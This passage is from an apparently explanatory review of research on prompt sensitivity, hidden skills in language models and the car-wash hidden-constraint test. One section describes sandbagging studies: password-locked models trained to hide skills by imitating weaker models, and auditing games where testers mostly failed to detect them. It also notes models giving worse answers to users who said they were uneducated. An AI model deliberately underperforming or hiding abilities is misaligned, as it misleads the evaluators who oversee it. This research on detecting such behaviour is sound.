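| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had little room to improve, which could hide some benefit from the expert prompt. The small DeepSeek model had plenty of room, but its average also barely moved. Another small model's scores ranged from 53.2% to 70.1% on a separate test of 77 questions. That difference disappeared on the larger set, so it may well have been noise from the short test.

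Step-by-step reasoning still helps, but these models do it without being told to. When Ku turned off the thinking phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning. The letter-only prompt restricted the visible answer but left the thinking phase on. Ku combined the expert role with the step-by-step method, so the experiment can't separate their effects, though together they made almost no difference.

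Ku left the exam questions themselves unchanged and reported averages, while Thakur and colleagues reworded questions and counted every failure. Average scores can therefore stay steady even when individual answers change. But the two studies used mostly different models, so their results don't show how often a model like GPT-5 would change its answer to a reworded LSAT question.

The evidence from late 2026 is also mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things to attend to first, such as a watercolour painting or a dog in a waterproof coat when rain starts to fall. Paraphrasing 262 prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in their choices. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of creative answers, the model most sensitive to rewording was Mistral Large 4. It scored 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with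 five rewordings. However, a creative request leaves more room for different readings than an exam question. Claude scored much lower on the eye charts with a reduced prompt, which shows that some current models still depend heavily on the prompt even when there is a right answer.

### Frames, salience and construal

Researchers can't tell from a change in accuracy how a prompt changed a model's behaviour. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate changes in three things: the frame, which sets the terms of a judgement; salience, which is the prominence of particular information; and construal, which is the kind of problem the task appears to be. They tested three small models: SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B.

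In the frame experiment, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The pairs stayed the same while the prompt emphasised one of these relations. Mistral's results were:

| Emphasis of the prompt | Overall accuracy | Implied pairs found | Contradictions found | Open pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 91.0% | 18.7% | 77.2% |
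| Implication | 61.4% | 89.2% | 5.4% | 89.2% |
| Contradiction | 71.0% | 89.8% | 45.2% | 77.8% |
| Uncertainty | 52.0% | 58.1% | 1.2% | 96.4% |

Mistral's answers of "contradiction" rose by 10.4% of all pairs, and its correct ones by about 8.8% of all pairs, so correct answers made up roughly 85% of the increase. A model could find more contradictions just by giving that answer more often, but with this share correct, Mistral could evidently recognise many contradictions that it missed under the plain prompt. This fits the idea of an unused skill.

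With the implication prompt, SmolLM2's answers of "implied" rose by 23.8% of all pairs, but only about a tenth of that increase was correct. The prompt seems mainly to have made the model repeat the emphasised label. Framing changed both models' answers, but improved only Mistral's judgements.

The salience experiment paired factual claims with possible evidence sentences. Asking Mistral to focus on refuting evidence raised the share of false claims it identified from 10.8% to 29.9%. However, the prompt also lowered the share of supported claims the model recognised from 70.7% to 37.7%, and overall accuracy fell.

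How the prompt framed the task had weaker effects. The models answered questions that required several facts, using prompts that framed the task as answering directly, finding a linking fact, or making a comparison. Matching the prompt to the type of question lowered each model's average combined score for the answer and its supporting facts by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

This fits poorly with the task-inference account, because construal is the closest of the three to specifying what type of task the model has. The prompt may have added little because the question already made the type of task clear. Kim and colleagues used only a few hand-written prompts, so their specific wording may also explain some of the differences between conditions.

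### What fine-tuning changes

Xie and colleagues' mathematical analysis describes a model that predicts text resembling its training documents. Fine-tuning changes which responses are likely, so how often each kind of text appeared in those documents no longer determines the probability of each task.

Davidson and colleagues found internal evidence of this change. Models can learn from worked examples after pretraining alone, but the vectors for instructions worked much better in fine-tuned models. They traced these vectors to training on chosen responses and on human preferences. Instruction vectors from a fine-tuned model could also steer the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore seems partly to teach a model to turn an instruction into a signal that its existing mechanisms can use.

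Fine-tuning may also make some learned content less likely to appear. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, asked GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for stories and practical advice about everyday problems. None of the 300 responses included a solution by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or similar means. When he asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials.

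This is a clear gap between what the models can write and what they tend to write, but it isn't evidence that they failed to use a skill they needed, since the stories didn't require miracles. Shigemura did all the classification himself and counted ambiguous cases as ordinary solutions. He suggests that fine-tuning caused the gap, but stories about deadlines and disagreements may seldom end in miracles anyway. Comparing the models with their versions from before fine-tuning would test his explanation.

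Reasoning training could reduce a model's dependence on the user's wording in another way. If the prompt lacks a cue, the model can supply it by writing, for example, "compare these as decimals" in its chain of thought. Ku's steady results fit this explanation, but the exam questions may have been clear enough under every prompt without such a cue. Varying the wording of ambiguous questions with the thinking phase on and off would help distinguish these two explanations.

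### Prediction or redescription?

The task-inference account implies that ambiguous examples should have less influence than clear ones, and Wang and colleagues found that pattern inside models. It also suggests that an internal task signal might work without the prompt that normally produces it, as Todd and colleagues' function vectors do. Both results come mostly from simple tasks with answers of a word or two, so they are weaker evidence about how a model approaches a legal question or a long programming task.

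The account can also explain a result too easily. If a new separator changes accuracy by 30 points, one can call it a cue for a different task, even though Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that separators are nearly neutral between tasks. Calling it a cue only restates the result unless someone has measured beforehand which tasks the separator suggests. The same applies to stated circumstances, such as telling an agent that it is in a simulation.

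There is also evidence against the strict Bayesian version. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing one more example. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes research in which language models broke this rule. A model could still infer tasks in a rougher way, but the formula would then only approximate its behaviour, not describe what it computes.

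Researchers could test the account more strictly by measuring how much "metres" changes a model's answers on one group of number pairs, then using that measurement to predict its errors on new pairs and in prompts with a second cue. If the cue helped with 9.11 but not with other numbers that look like software versions, the model would probably be responding to particular strings rather than inferring how to read the whole question. Errors that remained under every clear cue would need another explanation, such as a slip or a missing skill. Distinguishing a slip from a missing skill takes more thorough elicitation than adding one helpful word.

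## How can a missing skill be told from one that was not used?

Suppose a model writes a program that divides one number by another and crashes when the second number is zero. There are four possible explanations, and each predicts something different about what would fix the program.

| Explanation | In the example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The skill is absent | The model doesn't know that dividing by zero causes a crash | It fails under every wording, can't answer a direct question about zero, and improves only after extensive training |
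| The skill is present but not cued | Nothing in the request suggested checking the inputs | A general cue, such as "make it reliable", fixes the program without mentioning zero |
| The skill is cued but outweighed | The user asked for a reliable program but also for the shortest one possible | Removing the request for brevity fixes the program |
| The skill is present but withheld | Training has taught the model to write worse programs for certain users | A change that has nothing to do with the task, such as a different user name, fixes the program |

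A model can withhold a skill without intending to. The term covers every case in which training has made a model perform worse in situations it can recognise. A failure can also have more than one explanation, and a single crash may be a chance mistake, so testers need to run each version several times.

### When does a model have a skill?

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative range of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For translating French words into English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

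By this definition, one successful prompt can show that a model has a skill, but failed prompts can't prove that the skill is missing, because an untried prompt might still work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the test conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration. A careful report of a negative result therefore includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts and budget used.

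### Rewording the request

A tester could give the model four versions of the division request: a plain one, one that asks for a reliable program, one that asks for the shortest program, and one that asks for both. If the model fails on the plain version but succeeds when asked for reliability, it had the skill, but the plain request didn't cue it. If it fails when the tester asks for both, the request for brevity outweighed the request for reliability. The tester should also include a task that needs no check, as paired tests do, to catch a model that adds checks everywhere.

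Rewording a prompt can also reveal a skill that a model has but didn't use. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. The right answer doesn't depend on the user's education, so the better answers given to other users showed that the models could have answered these users better too.

A score far below chance can also be a sign of a hidden skill. Random guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right, so a model that reliably gets 5% must be using some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. This check doesn't work if the model imitates a weaker model, because its errors then look like ordinary ignorance.

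If no rewording works, the model is more likely to lack the skill, though the tester may have missed a prompt that would have worked. If one wording in twenty works, the tester should try it on new problems, since the success may have been luck.

### Asking about the missing step

The tester could ask, "What happens if the second number is zero?" A correct answer shows that the model can predict the crash when given that input, but not that it could have found the input itself, which is also a skill.

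One remedy is to ask about the fact in a separate conversation, much as researchers can take the evidence an agent had, present it out of context, and ask what it implies. Another is to give the model a false hint, such as a wrong intermediate result. If the model accepts the wrong result as readily as the right one, its success with the right one probably came from the hint.

*STaD* (2026) gives models some of the intermediate steps of a problem and tests whether they can finish it. On a test of arithmetic with dates and times, the models solved 18% to 46% of the problems unaided and more with this help. The researchers say the gain "does not reflect improved model capability" and conclude that the models lacked the skills needed for the missing steps. In a control experiment, they replaced the supplied values and found that leaked information didn't explain the gain.

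However, supplying a step would also help a model that could have done the step but skipped it. Asking the model for that step alone would help separate the two cases. *STaD* also counts a problem as solved if any of several assisted versions succeeds, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

Shigemura argued from models' responses to direct requests that they suppress miraculous solutions when writing stories and giving advice. But these solutions could also be missing because the story and advice prompts didn't cue them, or because more realistic solutions outweighed them.

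The direct requests also differed from the main prompts in requiring a list of examples rather than a story or advice. A better test would use the same story prompts but add permission to include supernatural elements, and Shigemura acknowledges that this permission might change the result. The models failed to give suitable examples in 15 of the 90 direct requests, so even a direct request can miss something a model has learned.

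### Worked examples

Worked examples can cue a skill without mentioning the step in question. A tester might show the model three programs that check their inputs, none of which involves division. If the model then adds a check for zero, it has probably used knowledge it already had. If one of the examples checks for zero, the model may have copied that check.

If a model fails a task even after seeing worked examples, that is weak evidence that it lacks the skill. In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues included a correct example in each prompt of multiple-choice questions, but trained the model to answer badly unless the prompt also contained a password. Without the password, the example wasn't enough to make the model use the skill it had.

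### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail 100 attempts in a row about 37% of the time, and 300 about 5% of the time. Three hundred straight failures are good evidence that the success rate is below about 1% with the prompt and tools used. They are much weaker evidence about other prompts, because every attempt may have started from the same misreading of the task.

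McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much extra attempts and longer runs help. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, let six models submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points when the models received only an acknowledgement, and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it a hint that users often can't provide.

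Even the 9.3-point gain may be too high, because a run counted as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. To reduce the role of luck, the researchers treated a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeded in at least two separate runs.

Larger token budgets helped on some tests and barely mattered on others. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved FrontierMath scores by an average of 11.7 points, though on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues caution that small gains may reflect their procedure, since other tools or ways of dividing the budget might help more.

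### Do benchmarks miss 82% of model performance?

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) combined repeated attempts with a choice among models. They ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks. Choosing among all the answers would reduce errors by an average of 82% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. In their subtitle, they describe this error reduction as model performance that benchmarks miss. The figure assumes a perfect judge that sees ten answers from every model, picks a right one whenever there is one, and costs nothing.

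Average accuracy rises from 82.4% to 95.2%, so average errors fall by 73%, from 17.6% to 4.8%. Averaging the percentage cuts on each benchmark gives a larger figure, but small gains on nearly solved tests then count heavily. On one set of Python problems, for example, raising accuracy from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% cut in errors.

A perfect judge can also make lucky guesses look like ability. GPQA Diamond is a science test with four options per question. If 21 models each guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 99.8% of the questions, so a perfect judge choosing among their guesses would score 99.8%. When it chooses among the models' real answers, one from each, it scores 100%.

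In a more cautious comparison, choosing among models reduces errors by 54% on average. This assumes the selector has advance information about which model is most likely to answer each question correctly, but no access to the answers. Fowler and colleagues also correct for the bias from picking the best of several noisy results. But a real selector would have to predict which model to use, and would sometimes be wrong. And because the gain comes from choosing among different models, it doesn't show that any one of them has an unused skill.

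The paper's conclusion describes both comparisons as matched in cost, but taking ten answers from every model cost an average of $9.34, compared with $0.17 for the best single model. The researchers expect that more efficient procedures could achieve the gains for less. All eleven researchers list a company named Martian as an affiliation. If Martian sells software that chooses among models, it has a commercial interest in reporting large gains.

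### Better tools

Tools can supply something that a model lacks. If the model runs its program with zero as an input and reads the error message, it can fix the crash without having known about the problem. Its success then shows what the model and the tool can do together.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harnesses on assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points if runs affected by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points if they count as failures. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4 to 6 points.

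Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results didn't support this. One of the three harnesses had a different web tool, so the gaps reflect differences in tools as well as in how the harnesses organised the work. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, which may have made a harness with a separate planning step more useful.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

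ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's context-management features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, it replaces earlier parts with a summary, a process called compaction.

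| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points.

The Provider Adapter mainly kept more of Astra's own earlier work available rather than supplying knowledge it lacked, so the high scores are strong evidence that Astra could work out the games and play them. The standard harness also tests whether a model can write notes good enough to continue from, and Astra may be weaker at that. ARC Prize still reports standard scores, partly because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

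The harnesses differ in more than one way, so the scores don't show which feature helped most. Their scores still differed by 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to none. If that setting turns private reasoning off completely, preserving it can't explain that gap, and better handling of the game history is a more likely cause.

OpenAI, which benefits from high scores, had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra later scored far higher with similar features, though on a different set of games, so the harness probably doesn't account for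 all of the difference between the two models.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

### How much training recovers a hidden skill?

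Light fine-tuning trains a model on a handful of examples. A few examples can't teach a model to program from scratch, so if its programming score rises sharply after this training, it probably had most of the skill already. Researchers can test this reasoning on models in which they have deliberately hidden a skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used the password to measure the hidden skill, then tried to recover it without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

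Training could also fail to recover a skill that was present. After training on demonstrations from a weaker model, a model often scored well below what it scored with the password. Without demonstrations, the researchers could reward correct answers, but this worked only if the model sometimes gave them. One model had learned to imitate a very small model that was bad at mathematics, so it gave few correct answers, and training recovered less of its skill.

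These results may make recovery look too easy, because the researchers had first trained most of the models to be good at the tasks. Tiny networks that had learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover the skill.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether testers could tell hidden skills from missing ones. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills unless the prompt contained a password. Another team tried to identify those two by reading the models' answers, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. When the testers could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

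Training on a single correct demonstration of the task recovered the full hidden performance in both models. But the testers missed the second model's hidden skill because they didn't have time to try this on the one task where the model hid it. Training the model on other tasks had not improved its performance on that one. A failed attempt to recover a skill is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it if the training used a different task.

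Training also improved models without hidden skills. Two of them gained 10 percentage points on one of the tests, so a gain of that size doesn't show that a model has a hidden skill. The password raised the score of the model that the testers missed by 13 points on a set of hacking challenges, while training raised it by about 35. Treating the whole gain from training as a measure of the hidden skill would have greatly overestimated it.

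Tic-tac-toe shows how a demonstration can provide the answer. After training on one winning game, most of the models won nearly every time. Their opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves from that game. Testers can avoid this by using new problems that the demonstration doesn't solve. They can also give the same training to a comparison model known to have no hidden skill, and see how much it improves.

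### Reading internal states

Taylor and colleagues also used probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. On many tasks, deception probes gave higher scores to one of the models with hidden skills, but they didn't detect the other. They also gave false alarms on harmless models, partly because the team that prepared the models had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

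Changing the internal activity, as Sandoval did with the decimals, gives stronger evidence than a probe.

Another method adds random noise to a model's weights. Noise can't add a skill, so an improvement suggests that it has disrupted whatever was holding the skill back. Taylor and colleagues divided each model's best accuracy across several noise levels by its accuracy without noise. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models hid a skill and 1.04 on tasks where they didn't. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to push the ratio above 1 by chance, so a ratio slightly above 1 on a single task is weak evidence of a hidden skill.

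Researchers are still working on how to tell a missing skill from an unused one. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a model's internal activity when it uses a skill with its activity when it hides the skill. Using the password that unlocks the skill would give the clearest comparison, but a tester who knew the password wouldn't need the method. The researchers instead write the beginning of the model's response, which recovers part of the skill, and look for attention heads whose activity changes. The method therefore needs a partial success to start from, which a tester may not have when every prompt has failed.

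## Why do models overlook a condition that the question leaves unstated?

A hidden constraint is an unstated condition that the right answer to a question depends on. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the best-known example to a February 2026 post on the social network Mastodon. A user told four leading chatbots that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

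Like Weeraman's question about the repair shop, this question can't by itself show whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. Researchers have since repeated the question many times, changed its wording, and looked inside models for the unstated condition.

### The car-wash test

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question using software from his company, Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. In the first run, 42 chose walking. He then asked each model ten more times.

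| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 1 to 8 | 15 | GPT-5 (7), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Most of the wrong answers gave the same reasons: the distance is short, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Some right answers gave reasons unrelated to the car's location. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

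Ten failures per model with one wording can't establish Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer isn't accessible to the 33 models that never gave it. GPT-5.2, one of the 33, chose driving in a later six-model *AI Roundtable Poll* on Opper's website and explained that walking would leave the car behind.

Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving. Wunderlich doesn't report why the others chose walking. They may have answered carelessly or imagined a different situation.

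There is little firm evidence of how the models of autumn 2026 answer the car-wash question. Opper's later polls are undated and give each model one vote. Walking won by 22 votes to 12 in Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll* and took 36 of 49 votes in its *AI Roundtable Poll* of 50 models. Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than Claude Opus 5, chose driving in a separate *AI Roundtable Poll*. A right answer from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because the question is now famous. In another poll on Opper's site, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose the car and cited accounts of the car-wash test.

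### Is it more than one odd question?

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 short questions covering 20 kinds of trap. One kind is the implicit physical constraint, such as when the user has to return a rental car to an agency across the street or get a boat to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The models averaged 40.0% on these questions, tied for the lowest score of any kind.

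The two oldest GPT models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, got none of these questions right, while the other six models averaged about 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 73%. These figures are rough because the category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the reported totals imply three, which would give each model 15 answers in the category. Turning on extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points, or just two answers, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7 points, or one answer.

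Tang argues that the models know a car must be present for a wash or repair, but fail to activate that knowledge. This may be right, but the benchmark records only whether the final answer is correct. It has no separate question about whether, for example, the boat has to be at the dock. Tang also calls the questions trivially easy for people, but didn't test them on people.

### Distance against the goal

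Li and colleagues examined which part of the car-wash question determines the answer. They used open models, whose output probabilities they could read directly, and calculated a score for each version of the question:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favors walking. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 2.2 on the original question, or odds of about nine to one for walking.

The researchers then replaced either the distance or the goal and measured how much the score changed. In the first version of their paper, they reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal in six models. In the latest version, they treat this ratio as only a rough ranking, because the ratio depends heavily on the replacement text. It is generally largest when 100 metres becomes 100 kilometres and washing the car becomes buying a coffee. With vaguer replacements, the ratio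 ranged from 1.2 to 19 in the same six models. With these replacements, the goal had twice as much influence as the distance in a seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B.

Another experiment varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, all seven models' preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both destinations, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97.

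The goal still had an effect. At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B favoured walking by about 450 to 1 for the coffee shop and 11 to 1 for the car wash. The goal of washing the car cut the odds of walking by a factor of about 40, but not enough to change the answer. The model seems to have treated the goal as one consideration to weigh against the distance. GPT-OSS-120B weighed the two similarly, but favoured driving enough to give the right answer even at 10 metres.

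The models could not write a chain of thought before they were scored, so their scores may not match a chatbot's answers. GPT-OSS-120B's scores favored driving on all six wordings of the question in this test, but it chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs.

The revision also reversed a finding about cue strength. In the first version, stronger cues, such as a shorter distance, did not reliably make models less accurate. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were failing to activate the constraint, rather than weighing it against the cue. The latest version compares 19 scenarios, each with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. Average accuracy is 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue, as one would expect if models weigh the cue against the constraint.

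### Why one side of a question isn't enough

A model that always says "drive" would answer the car-wash question correctly without thinking about the car. A paired test catches this by adding a nearly identical question in which the car doesn't need to be there, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. The model gets credit only if both answers are right.

| Invented model | Right with the constraint | Right without it | Right on both |
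|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always says "walk" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Right 80% of the time on each, with independent errors | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.8, which assumes the errors are independent. If they aren't, it could range from 60%, when the model never gets both versions of a pair wrong, to 80%, when it always gets both right or both wrong.

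In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that no model answered more than 75% of 500 questions correctly in all ten runs. That figure combined questions with and without the constraint. On the questions with the constraint, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.5% correctly in all ten runs. Many of the pairs, each made up of one question with the constraint and one without, were also poorly matched. In a sample of 100, the two versions differed in length by ten words on average, so a model might have answered them differently for reasons unrelated to the constraint.

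The researchers therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs whose two versions differ in length by at most two words. Human raters had to agree on the better action for each version, and the edit had to reverse their choice. The car-wash scenario from the earlier set failed this validation even after a rewrite, but the published list doesn't show which version caused the failure.

Li and colleagues gave the pairs to ten models in July 2026 and sampled seven answers to each question. The table shows five of the models. The last column covers the 16 scenarios that, like the car wash one, require something to be present at the destination.

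| Model | Right with the constraint | Right without it | Pairs with both right | Right with a presence constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 82 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 81 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 63 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 41 | 28% |

The pair counts use each model's most frequent answer. Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect on the questions with a constraint but ranks fourth of the ten models on pairs, because it often applies constraints that aren't there. All ten models were less accurate on the questions without the constraint than on those with it.

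The models' errors on the two sides of a pair were far from independent. If they had been, Llama 4 Scout would have got both sides wrong in about eight pairs. It did so in only one, and the other nine models never did. When the models failed a pair, they nearly always gave the same answer to both versions, as if the edit had made no difference. A model that fails this way and has 80% accuracy on each side would get about 60% of pairs right, compared with 64% if its errors were independent.

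Presence constraints were the hardest kind to notice. The ten models averaged 73% on them, compared with 92% to nearly 100% on the other four kinds, which cover problems such as a sofa too heavy to carry or a shop that has closed. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

CORE-100 has three limitations. The raters who supplied the right answers also determined which scenarios stayed in the set, so their agreement overstates how well other people would do. Claude, an AI model, drafted the texts. The forced choice prevents the model being tested from asking where the car is, which might be the most helpful reply.

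### Do better prompts help?

Li and colleagues cite research by Heejin Jo in which structured prompting raised one model's accuracy on the car-wash question from 30% to 85%. Without a paired question, this gain doesn't show whether the prompt made the model better at noticing the constraint or just more inclined to say "drive".

The first version of *The Model Says Walk* reported a similar success. Telling models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering raised average accuracy by 9 points for Llama 4 Scout and 6 for GPT-5.4, but did not raise it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The latest version separates questions with a constraint from those without, and counts a question as correct only if the model got it right in all ten runs. On that measure, the prompt lowered Llama 4 Scout's score on questions with a constraint, the kind it was meant to help with, from 66.9% to 57.0%, and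 raised its score on questions without one from 28.4% to 58.2%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds.

GPT-5.4's improvement did not carry over to CORE-100. The researchers tested four models with three prompts, which asked them to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. They measured selectivity, which is how much more often a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint is present than when it is absent. A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

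Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, the only gain among the 12 combinations that survived correction for multiple comparisons. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. A fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. This prompt made the model apply the constraint even when the constraint was absent.

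Three of the four models already scored above 90% when the constraint was present, so the prompts could not improve their results much. But the models made many errors when the constraint was absent, and the prompts rarely reduced them. The experiment used one wording of each prompt, so other wordings might work better.

Stating the missing condition helped the models that tended to overlook it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-5.4's from 92% to 97%. A neutral clause of similar length and form made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the hint's content rather than the extra text. As with other hints, though, this doesn't show that the models could have supplied the condition themselves.

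### Looking for the constraint inside a model

Li, Krishnan and Padman, three of the same researchers, looked for the constraint in models' internal activity. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), they argue that models represent the constraint but don't reliably use it when they choose an answer, which they call a conditional activation bottleneck. They ran four tests on two open models to identify this bottleneck.

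| Test | Standard | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: a probe detects whether the constraint applies | Over 80% accuracy | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry: the probe does equally well with and without the constraint | Gap of at most 5 points | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing: the probe's reading predicts the model's preference | Correlation of at least 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
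| Repair: activity copied from a prompt that states the constraint improves the answer | More than 1 unit of improvement with the constraint, at most 1 unit of change without it | +6.38 and −0.84 | −0.07 and +0.03 |

The repair test measures the odds of the right answer on the same logarithmic scale as the car-wash score, so a rise of 6.38 multiplies those odds by about 590.

The researchers say a model has the bottleneck if it fails only the routing test. Only Qwen3-14B meets that definition. GPT-OSS-20B fails the repair test as well as the routing test, yet they describe it as the textbook case of a routing failure. They suggest that changing a single layer may not be enough to repair it.

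The Qwen3-14B result is evidence that information about the constraint can change the model's answer. But the model already favoured the right answer by 1.40 units on average before the repair, and an average gain doesn't show how many wrong answers became right. The copied activity came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so it may have carried the answer along with the condition. The small change on questions without the constraint is evidence against this, because activity that simply inserted the answer "drive" should have disrupted those answers more.

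The probe results are weaker evidence of knowledge, because the probe learned to tell questions with the constraint from those without it and could do this partly from their wording. It passed the 80% mark by layer 4 in Qwen3-14B and layer 2 in GPT-OSS-20B, before most of the network had processed the question. Li and colleagues tested it on scenarios it hadn't seen, so it had not just memorised particular questions. But they collected their data in May 2026, before the July validation of CORE-100, and their similarly named set may have included pairs that differed in more than the constraint. Repeating the experiment on the validated pairs would be a better test.

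*The Model Says Walk* also reports sharply different effects of prompting from those found on the validated pairs. Prompting GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions lowered its accuracy on questions without the constraint by about 45 points on the validated pairs, but by only 5 points in *The Model Says Walk*. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same prompt lowered accuracy by 35 points in one study and raised it by 3 in the other.

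Grading may explain part of this difference. The bottleneck study used an AI judge, while CORE-100 reads the model's choice directly. When CORE-100 gave a judge the hidden constraint along with answers to questions from which it had been removed, the judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It is unclear whether the bottleneck study's judge made the same mistake, but one of the study's tables includes an accuracy of −0.02, which is impossible. The tests of internal activity don't depend on the judge, so they deserve more trust than the prompting results.

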